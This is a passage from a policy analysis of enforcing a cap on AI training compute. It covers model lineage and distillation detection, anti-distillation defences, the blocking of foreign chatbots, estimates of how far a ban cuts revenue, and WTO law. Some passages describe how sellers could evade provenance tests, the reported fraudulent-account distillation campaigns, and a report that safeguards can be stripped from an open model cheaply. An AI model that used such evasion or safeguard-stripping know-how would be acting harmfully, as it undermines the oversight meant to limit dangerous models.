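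Evasion may also damage the product. The altered models that Hu and colleagues missed had often lost much of their general ability. For one source model, the missed versions scored about 20 percent lower on average on standard tests. These were ordinary modifications, however, and a careful evader might do less damage.

Officials could make evasion harder by keeping their test prompts secret and changing them often. But a firm accused of selling a banned model would want to see the evidence, and a court might require officials to disclose it. A test based on training order avoids this conflict because it does not rely on secrecy. With other tests, officials would be safer treating a match as grounds for demanding the seller's training records than as proof, so that a seller with complete records could clear itself.

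### When only text passes between models

Distillation is harder to trace because the student model trains on answers written by the teacher model and receives none of its weights. When the student starts from the weights of an open model, as it often does, comparing weights will correctly link it to that model but reveal nothing about the teacher.

DeepSeek has published several models that it made by training Chinese Qwen models and American Llama models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues tested five of them. For all five, the model each had started from was among the two closest matches, but it was the closest match for only one.

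The teacher was much harder to identify. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, stood in for R1, and the students as a group did not resemble it significantly more than other models did (p = 0.13). Several models from other Chinese developers agreed with V3 at least as often. One hint of the teacher's influence was that a Llama model agreed with V3 on 69 percent of prompts, while the student made from the same Llama base agreed on 79 percent.

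Tests designed to detect distillation do better. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a student model with an earlier version of it. If the later version has improved much more at predicting one teacher's text than other teachers' text, it probably learned from that teacher. They correctly identified R1 as the teacher, from ten candidates, for all seven public student models they tested.

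It was harder to tell whether the teacher was among the candidates at all. Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in 13 of 19 students that they had trained themselves. When they removed the true teacher from the list, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in zero to five of the 19 cases, depending on whether they had calibrated the test on students of the same teacher. The test also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning, which some models write out before they answer. It never identified R1 when given only R1's final answers.

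Another weakness is the need for an earlier version of the student, which its developer may not have published. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. A student picks up some of its teacher's sentence patterns along with its knowledge, so the method replaces each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts the sequences that recur. It was tested on 12 public models that other developers had made by training R1's students further, and it recognised R1's patterns in all of them. It also detected 18 of 19 students freshly distilled on mathematics, and 15 in a separate group trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method never wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

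Jang and colleagues also found that later training on other text can make the earlier teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result does not show that a firm avoided Model H's answers. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the teacher became identifiable after the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. A positive result can therefore show that a student trained on a teacher's answers, but not how much of its ability came from them.

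### Two generations from Model H

Suppose a software company in a party state wants a cheap model for its own products. Through an office abroad, it buys hosted access to Model H and collects 10 billion tokens of answers. At two operations per parameter per token, the answers take

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is 1/15,000 of the compute used to train Model H. If the developer charged $10 per million tokens, the company would pay $100,000 to learn from a model that cost $84 million to train.

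The company then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including these answers. This is the lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP described earlier, and it takes place in a data centre that inspectors can visit. An inspector who repeated parts of the training would find the company's records accurate. An origin rule based on where the main training run took place would classify the student as a domestic product, even though some of its ability comes from a training run that the parties had forbidden.

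A year later, a second company in the party state buys 10 billion tokens from the first company's model and uses them to train another model of the same size. It has never dealt with the haven and may not know how the first company trained its model. Whether the two students exceed the cap depends on what lawmakers choose to count:

| Compute counted | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
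| Its own training | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Its own training, plus writing the answers it learned from | 9.04 × 10^23 | 9.01 × 10^23 |
| Its own training, plus all the training behind its teacher | 6.09 × 10^25 | 6.18 × 10^25 |

Under the first two methods, both students are lawful. Under the third, both are about six times over the cap, as is every later model that learns from either. If Model H and each of its descendants taught three models, Model H would have 39 descendants after three generations.

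The third method would also penalise lawful distillation. If a firm trained a teacher with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and a student with 9 × 10^23, each run would stay under the cap but the total would exceed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. Lawmakers could avoid this by asking whether any single model in the chain exceeded the cap, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

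Tracing the second student to Model H would be difficult. The closest match would probably be the first student, and Jang and colleagues warn that models linked by distillation may write too similarly for a test to tell them apart. The 12 models they traced to R1 had inherited the weights of R1's students, so they were easier to trace than a student's student would be. Qiu and colleagues found that the signal weakens with each generation even when each model inherits the previous one's weights.

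### How much ability passes to the student

Some experiments suggest that a student model needs little text. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which a base model fine-tuned on only tens of thousands of written-out solutions outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. Fifty thousand solutions of 5,000 tokens each would total 250 million tokens, one-fortieth of what the company bought from Model H. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that distilled models have matched and sometimes surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost.

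These results do not show that a small student can acquire everything a large teacher knows. The base model in the 2024 study had already learned a lot in its own training, and the solutions may mainly have taught it to use that knowledge. A student can also beat its teacher on the kind of problem it practised while remaining worse at most other things. The company's model would probably gain most in skills that Model H can demonstrate in writing, such as mathematics and programming. It would have less room for obscure facts because it has less than a sixth of Model H's active parameters.

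Developers have clearly found distillation worth a lot of effort. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. At 625 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would produce 10 billion tokens, the amount in the example. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation.

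NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published that month, makes the broader accusation that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has made their work significantly faster and cheaper.

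The accusers have an interest in this account, since it supports restrictions on their rivals. The number of exchanges indicates how hard the companies tried but doesn't measure how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI industry. Researchers could better measure the benefit by training two identical student models, one on a strong teacher's answers and one on the same amount of good text from other sources, and comparing them on a wide range of tasks. Repeating this with teachers of different sizes would show how much of the benefit depends on the teacher having exceeded the cap.

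### Can a developer prevent distillation?

Developers look for distillation mainly by monitoring their customers. Rawat and colleagues mention signals such as network addresses and patterns in customers' requests. Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts this way, but only after millions of exchanges. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The security agencies say that Chinese companies also spread their requests over many providers and resellers so that no single company sees the whole pattern.

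Firms get some of the text they train on indirectly, not from the model's developer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct campaigns may be simple to stop, but sees no easy answer to companies that buy other people's conversations with a model. A firm in a party state could obtain Model H's answers in the same way, without holding an account with its developer.

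A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training, most simply by hiding the model's reasoning and showing only the answer or a short summary. This keeps the most instructive text from student models, but investigators also lose the evidence they need for Rawat and colleagues' test.

Another approach is to show the reasoning but alter it so that a student learns less from it. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that stronger protection often makes answers less accurate and the language less natural. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that one well-known method sometimes made a model switch to another language partway through its reasoning on an English question, which paying customers would notice too. Newer methods try to reduce the damage by rewriting the reasoning after the model has produced it. *Information-Preserving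 Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* reports that its rewriting hindered students with up to 32 billion parameters, about the size of the model in the example.

Watermarks are meant to detect distillation, not prevent it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes how to hide a statistical pattern in a teacher model's reasoning so that a student model trained on that reasoning may reproduce the pattern. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove such marks.

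All of these measures depend on the teacher's developer. Model H's developer might adopt them to stop competitors from copying its product cheaply, which would also help the parties. But it might prefer to sell its answers as training data, especially if a ban had kept Model H out of the party states. If it released the weights, anyone could generate answers on their own machines, where the developer could not monitor accounts or alter the text.

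### Which descendants to ban

The parties would have to decide how far a ban on Model H extended. For descendants that inherit its weights, counting compute cumulatively gives a clear answer and avoids the loophole in the EU's one-third threshold. For distilled models there are three main options. The table compares them, using 100 million tokens as an example of a threshold:

| Model | Ban every descendant | Ban above 100 million tokens of Model H's text | Ban only inherited weights |
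|---|---|---|---|
| Medical version of Model H | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| First student (10 billion tokens) | Barred | Barred | Admitted |
| Second student (none directly) | Barred | Admitted | Admitted |
| Model trained on web pages that include 10 million tokens by Model H | Barred | Admitted | Admitted |

Banning every descendant would give firms the strongest reason to avoid Model H. Such a ban would resemble the American law on Xinjiang, which bars goods that contain even a little forbidden cotton. But text spreads more easily than cotton, because people would post Model H's answers on websites and developers who collected training data from the web would pick them up without knowing. After a few years, hardly any developer could prove that its data contained none of these answers. Officials would have to either ban most new models or enforce the rule selectively.

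A threshold would spare these developers, but lawmakers would have to choose what to measure. The share of training data that came from Model H would be a poor choice, because its answers made up only 0.2 percent of the first student's data. Assigning each student a share of Model H's training compute would not work either. If Model H wrote 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the first student's 10 billion would be assigned a thousandth of that compute, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the student would still be far below the cap.

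A limit set as an absolute number of tokens is more sensible, since the experiments with written-out solutions suggest that a few hundred million may be enough to matter. No lineage test can measure that number, so officials would have to rely on purchase records and audits of the training data. A firm could also stay below the limit by taking some text from Model H and the rest from its student models, unless the rule counted that text too.

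The third option, a ban only on inherited weights, would be the easiest to enforce. Officials could test distilled models for dangerous abilities like any other product, and the parties' own companies would get some of the benefit of Model H. But this option would also weaken the ban's effect on developers abroad. The developer in the earlier example sells a lawful model in party states, which make up 70 percent of the world market, and Model H everywhere else. Under a perfect block, Model H had to have 1.6 times the lawful model's potential revenue to be worth training. If learning from Model H lets the lawful model earn 20 percent more in the party states, or $420 million instead of $350 million, Model H has to earn only $164 million in the rest of the world. The multiple then falls to 1.1, so the developer would lose very little by breaking the cap.

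This suggests treating the developer of Model H more strictly than other firms. The parties could refuse every model that it or its affiliates had distilled from Model H, which would remove the extra revenue in the calculation. They could prohibit independent domestic firms from knowingly buying or collecting large amounts of Model H's text for training, and require them to keep records of where their data came from. A distillation test could help officials decide whose records to examine. The second company in the example would not be at fault unless it knew how the first had trained its model. Some ability from the forbidden run would still reach the market through firms like this one, unless the parties banned models whose makers had done nothing wrong.

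## Can a block be carried out? Evidence from restrictions on AI models so far

No government has yet excluded a model because of the compute used to train it, but since 2023 several have blocked foreign chatbots or banned Chinese models from government offices, citing privacy and national security. A ban on Model H would use much the same methods, so these cases give some idea of how much use it could prevent on each route into a party state.

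### Blocking a service hosted abroad

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. When Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with users' data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But removing an app from a store does not delete it from people's phones, and users can still reach a chatbot through its website unless internet providers block the site.

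South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and resumed them in late April once it had revised its privacy terms. Existing users could keep using the app during the suspension. DeepSeek changed its conduct to regain a market, but unlike the developer of Model H, it only had to change how it handled data.

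There seems to be no published estimate of how much either measure reduced DeepSeek's use. The best evidence on how users respond comes from an earlier Italian case. At the end of March 2023, the same authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about a month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. The main comparison covered the last Monday and Tuesday before the block and the first Monday and Tuesday after it began.

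Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the usual 2.4 percent. Over the next three working days, the researchers found no clear difference between Italy and the other countries.

The paper's abstract overstates this as a 50 percent fall in output. These programmers' total activity did not measurably fall, and programmers who listed no organisation released new versions about as often as before. The main comparison tests four measures of activity in two groups, and only one of the eight results is statistically significant. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

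There is clearer evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block. Many would have needed a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated they would have been without it. The increase averaged 21 points over the week. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about a tenth, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

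These figures do not show how many people returned to ChatGPT. Programmers might have recovered so quickly because they bypassed the block or because they switched to other AI tools. The initial dip may also have been due to chance.

Companies may have found the block harder to get around than individuals did. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study of Italian firms' share prices during the block, which found that the block had hurt productivity. Share prices mostly reflect investors' expectations, so this evidence is indirect, but investors would have had little reason to worry if they thought every firm could keep using ChatGPT through a VPN.

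A provider that cooperates can cut off access much more thoroughly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

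A ban on Model H would be easier for a willing provider to apply, because it would depend on users' location, not their nationality. Network addresses and billing details usually reveal a user's country, so the developer could close the service only in the party states, as OpenAI did in Italy. But a developer in a haven would lose money by cooperating, so the party would probably have to rely on intermediaries such as internet providers and payment companies.

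Users who lose one model may also turn to another. Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* relays a report that a surge in the use of Chinese AI coincided with Anthropic's suspension of its two models. The timing does not prove that the suspension caused the surge. The parties to a compute cap would welcome such switching as long as customers moved to lawful models.

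Small providers with no reputation to protect can be harder to control than large ones. The European Union recently banned apps that use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. Zazoom's *L'UE ha bandito le app che spogliano le donne con l'IA* (2026) reports that two independent researchers found many of these apps still working in Italy and Germany. The ban is too new for this finding to show whether it works, but enforcement still requires someone to find each service and make an intermediary block it.

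### Clouds, repositories and copies already made

An American company can download a Chinese model's open weights and run them on its own servers or a cloud company's, without sending anything to China. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, which now come mainly from China.

In 2026, American officials debated whether to bar US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Such a ban could have missed much of the hosting of these models, because a cloud company can run freely released weights without a contract with the developer. To be effective against Model H, a ban would have to prohibit hosting the model, even by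 cloud companies that have no dealings with its developer.

Cloud companies could be a useful point of control even after the weights were public. Model H's weights take up at least 200 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model at a useful speed would take at least three of these chips, or two if each weight were stored with half as many digits. Three would cost about $93,000 to buy or $6 an hour to rent. Few individuals own such hardware, so most people with a copy of Model H would still need to rent chips. A party could order cloud companies to remove Model H from their catalogues and to ask customers who rent bare machines what they are running. Honest customers would comply, but others could give the model a different name.

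An order to a repository, a website that stores model files for download, would achieve less. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Deleting the file would not remove copies already downloaded, and copying 200 gigabytes takes about 27 minutes at a gigabit per second. If the order came a week after release, most firms that badly wanted the model would already have it.

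The order would still make updates harder to obtain. Model H would gradually fall behind newer models, and the same restrictions would apply to each successor. So a ban on downloads might barely reduce use of Model H in the first month but noticeably reduce use of haven-trained models after two years.

The American government has not tried to control released weights in this way. In the summer of 2026, the White House prepared a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release new models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

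### Chinese models inside American products

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb, the home rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. In July they added DoorDash, a food delivery company, to the inquiry. The House Select Committee on China announced the resulting report on 20 November in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

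Anysphere sold a model called Composer 2 under its own name but had built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers had no official register to check, and the connection became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. A ban that depended on such discoveries would miss any product that nobody had a reason to examine.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb says most of its AI activity runs on American models.

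DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. This is encouraging for a ban because it suggests that a large company can identify the models it uses and replace most of them quickly. A transition period of about six months would cover the difficult cases.

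The main finding of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee was that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. In the report's foreword, the chairmen explain that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products that do not disclose its origin. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer, and Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use the technology.

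Other statistics are also incomplete. Download counts don't show whether a model is used for a student's experiment or a service with millions of users. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, measures how much text its customers process, and its three most popular models in October were all Chinese. But its figures exclude models that companies run on their own servers.

The committees compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. A congressional committee warned about them in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is a reasonable argument for acting early, although the DoorDash example suggests that most models are far cheaper to replace than radio towers.

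*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials that would show buyers which models a product contains. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

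A bill of materials would give the parties the supplier records they need for a ban on products that contain Model H. The bill could list a model's ancestors and their training compute instead of naming a country.

### American restrictions at the end of 2026

The clearest American prohibition applies to the government's own use. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the department published the order three months later. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the department's reasons, which include the transfer of data to servers in China and the possibility of malware.

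Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Even inside government, a ban on one company leaves other Chinese models available. In September, Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The US government has also put some Chinese developers, including Zhipu, on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of organisations to which American firms may not export certain goods without a licence. The list limits what American firms can sell to Zhipu but does not stop them from downloading its models. In September 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, judged Zhipu's newest model more capable of cyberattacks than any other open-weight model released by then.

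Officials have considered going further several times. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes attempts at de facto bans on foreign open models before the release of Kimi K3. Officials afterwards discussed options including sanctions and a trade blacklist, but the administration backed off for the time being. A source quoted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* described a "slower and more durable" approach that relies on procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies.

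In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) that officials were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people told Reuters about the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. At that point, the government had warned about Chinese AI companies but had not restricted or punished them, apart from measures such as the procurement order and the Entity List.

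Public disclosure might discourage companies that worry about their reputation. It would also give officials their first broad record of who uses which model, if companies answered honestly. Anysphere's case suggests that some would prefer not to, so the duty would need audits or penalties. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects companies to ignore security to get lower initial costs.

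### Which models the rules cover

The wording of a rule matters because a company can change a model's name and weights. An executive order from early 2025, described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), bars a US state's employees from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on government-issued devices. It also covers contractors who use state equipment and anyone on the state's wireless networks. The order identifies the AI by its developer and does not mention modified versions.

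A proposed Senate bill uses a narrower definition. As summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. An American company's chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights would probably fall outside this definition, because High-Flyer did not develop or provide it.

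The July 2026 order goes much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), it covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a plain reading, the three texts would apply as follows:

| What an agency uses | State order, 2025 | Senate bill | Federal order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
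| DeepSeek's own app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek's weights, hosted by an American company | Probably covered | Probably not | Covered |
| An American product built on a modified DeepSeek model | Unclear | Probably not | Covered |
| Another firm's model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Software that engineers wrote with DeepSeek's help | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

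The last two rows are uncertain because "developed using" could refer to what a product contains or to any tool its makers used. Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying countries has the same ambiguity. Even the clearer parts of the order will be hard to apply. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking third-party uses of DeepSeek a major challenge.

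All three texts define what they cover by company, and none refers to training compute. The parties to a cap could copy this approach by listing developers known to have exceeded the cap. Covering affiliates, as the federal order does, would make it harder for a developer to escape the list through a new company, provided officials could find out who owned that company.

### How much use and revenue a ban could remove

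No study has measured the effect of a ban on all the routes, so any ranking is a matter of judgement. From the most to the least controllable, a reasonable order would be:

| Route into a party state | Who would have to obey | Likely reduction in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model H in a local cloud company's catalogue | The cloud company | Nearly all |
| Hosted abroad, used by large firms | The firms themselves | Most |
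| Model H inside a large firm's product | The seller and its suppliers | Most, once they know about it |
| Hosted abroad, used by individuals | Internet, app store and payment companies | Some, perhaps half |
| Downloaded copies | Everyone who has one | Little, outside large firms |
| Goods and services made abroad with Model H's help | Importers | Almost none |

Nobody has seriously tried to control the last route. In a related case described by Engadget, Apple uses Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. An American ban on domestic use would not affect those phones, and according to Engadget, it would be difficult to demand that companies change their operations abroad.

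Whether users comply with a block depends mainly on how much they risk by breaking it. A large firm has lawyers, auditors and employees who might report it, and the three companies in the House inquiry all handed over documents and briefed investigators. An individual with a VPN runs little risk. Criminals are already breaking the law, so another prohibition would do little to deter them. The House report describes a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also says that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusals of harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

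The incentive for a developer to respect the cap depends on q, the fraction of its revenue in the party states that a ban removes. This can be very different from the fraction of use that it removes. Suppose Model H is available only as a hosted service, and large firms provide 60 percent of its revenue in the party states. If a ban stopped 95 percent of their payments and half of everybody else's, then

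q = (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.77.

With the parties making up 70 percent of the world market, Model H would then need about 2.2 times the potential revenue of a lawful model to be the better investment, before counting training costs. If the ban stopped only a fifth of the other customers' payments, q would fall to 0.65 and the multiple to 1.8. These shares are invented, but they show that a ban could be costly for a developer even if many individuals evaded it.

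Controlling payments could raise q further. A VPN can hide where a user is, but not from the user's bank, and a party can order its banks to refuse the charge. People who got around the block would then have to pay through a foreign reseller or use a free version, which earns the developer little or nothing.

Open weights can widen the gap between a ban's effect on use and its effect on revenue. The foreword to the House report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If Model H's developer did the same, large firms might account for 80 percent of its revenue in the party states but only 40 percent of use there. Suppose a ban stopped 95 percent of large firms' use and payments, half of other users' payments, and a tenth of other users' use. It would remove 86 percent of the revenue but only 44 percent of the use.

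Such a ban could discourage a commercial developer from training another model above the cap, but it would do much less to protect the parties from misuse of Model H, because most of the criminals would keep using it. Where the weights are free, as they were for Airbnb and DoorDash, a ban on downloads costs the developer almost nothing. The House report also says that state investors help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and similar support in a haven could make even a high q ineffective.

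### How to measure q

Researchers could estimate q for hosted access by comparing payments from a country that blocks a model with payments from similar countries that do not. Banks and card networks already record them. The estimate is

q = 1 − (A₂ / A₁) ÷ (B₂ / B₁),

where A₁ and A₂ are the payments from the blocked country before and after the ban, and B₁ and B₂ are those from the other countries. If payments from the blocked country fell from $10 million to $4 million a month while payments elsewhere rose from $10 million to $12 million, q would be 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. Researchers would also have to look for purchases through resellers, which could make the ban seem more effective than it was.

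A separate survey would have to measure free use, because payment data don't capture it. Volunteers could install software that records which AI services they use, including through a VPN. They would have to join before the government announced the ban, because people who planned to break it would be less likely to sign up afterwards.

Officials could choose 400 products at random, ask the sellers which models the products contain, and then check the answers with lineage tests and company records. If sellers declared a banned model in 2 percent of the products and the checks found one in 8 percent, three-quarters of the use would be undeclared. A sample of 400 would put the true share of products with a banned model between roughly 5 and 11 percent. Officials should repeat these measurements after a month, six months and a year, because users learn to get around a block while the banned model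 becomes less useful than newer ones.

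## Would a block be lawful under trade law and domestic law?

If the parties banned Model H, the haven's government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that they had broken their trade commitments, and the developer or its customers could sue in the parties' own courts. A haven outside the WTO could not bring a complaint there, but nearly every trading country is a member. No WTO panel has ruled on a ban on an AI model, so the arguments rest on older disputes, such as those over shrimp and online betting.

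### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO covers goods mainly under GATT and services under GATS. GATT's main duties apply to all goods, but the most demanding duties in GATS apply only to sectors that a government has promised to open. Governments listed those sectors in schedules, mostly in the 1990s, before anyone sold access to a language model.

Trager and colleagues concede it is debatable whether trade law covers AI. They assume it does because the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, has applied old promises to new technology. In a dispute about China, it held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered music sold online.

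| How Model H arrives | Likely status | What a ban would probably breach |
|---|---|---|
| On a portable drive or inside a car | Good | GATT's general prohibition on import bans |
| As a download | Disputed | Depends on whether it is a good or a service |
| From servers abroad | Service | Market access, if the party has opened the sector |
| From a domestic cloud company | Service | Possibly nothing, since the supplier is local |

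Two other duties forbid discrimination. The first, most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a government to treat like products from all WTO members equally. A rule that refused every model from an uncertified country would plainly breach this duty, because it would ban a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in the haven while allowing the sale of an identical model from a certified country.

National treatment requires a government to treat imports no worse than like domestic products. For goods, panels judge likeness mainly by a product's physical properties and uses, its tariff category and whether buyers see it as a substitute. A domestic model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matched Model H might therefore count as "like" it. The party could answer that it also bans domestic models above the cap, so it doesn't treat any model worse for being foreign. That answer is fairly good if the rule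 is based on compute, but it doesn't work if the rule is based on the country of training.

### Exceptions for life and public order

A government that breaches these duties can still win by relying on an exception. Both agreements allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, and GATS also allows measures necessary to maintain public order, if the threat to society is genuine and serious. The government must then satisfy the exception's opening clause, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade.

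To decide whether a measure is "necessary", a panel considers four things, in Trager and colleagues' summary:

1. how important the public interest behind the measure is;
2. how much the measure contributes to its objective;
3. how much it restricts trade;
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is "reasonably available", given the importance of the interest.

*US–Gambling* is the closest precedent for hosted access. Companies in Antigua and Barbuda took bets from Americans over the internet, which three US federal laws made illegal. Antigua brought a WTO complaint in 2003. The United States argued that it had never promised to open gambling to foreign suppliers, but the WTO's Appellate Body found in 2005 that the US schedule of commitments included gambling under a heading for recreational services. It also held that a ban on remote supply breaches a market-access commitment because it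 effectively limits the number of suppliers to zero.

The Appellate Body nevertheless accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, reversing a lower panel that had disagreed because the United States had not first consulted Antigua. The American defence failed only because the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied equally to domestic and foreign suppliers. Another US law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

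For Model H, the ruling means that a party can ban a service supplied entirely from foreign servers if the danger is serious enough, but that a single exemption for domestic firms could make the ban unlawful. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, for example, allows medical exceptions to its limit. If a party's own hospitals could buy a model trained under such an exception while a similar model from the haven stayed illegal, the haven could cite the difference as evidence of discrimination, as Antigua cited the Horseracing Act.

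The Appellate Body declined to rule on whether restrictions on consumers, rather than suppliers, breach the market-access duty. A law forbidding large companies to use Model H might therefore be legally safer than one forbidding the developer to offer it. The ban on company use would also work reasonably well, since large companies are the customers most likely to obey.

### Shrimp, turtles and how a product was made

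A compute cap is a process rule, meaning that it regulates how a product is made. Until *US–Shrimp*, many trade lawyers thought that WTO law did not allow a country to ban imports on that basis. Shrimp trawlers were drowning endangered sea turtles, and a cheap device in the net lets most turtles escape. The United States required its own boats to use the device and banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles to a comparable standard. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

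In 1998 the Appellate Body held that such a ban could fall within an exception, even though the banned shrimp were no different from other shrimp. But it ruled against the United States because of how officials had applied the law. They had in practice demanded that other countries adopt the American programme, and had refused shrimp caught with the approved device if the boat came from an uncertified country. They had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not negotiated seriously with the complainants, and had given some countries three years to adapt and others about four months.

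The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines. It accepted different programmes if they protected turtles equally well, let in shrimp caught with the device from any country, and opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised measure and lost in 2001.

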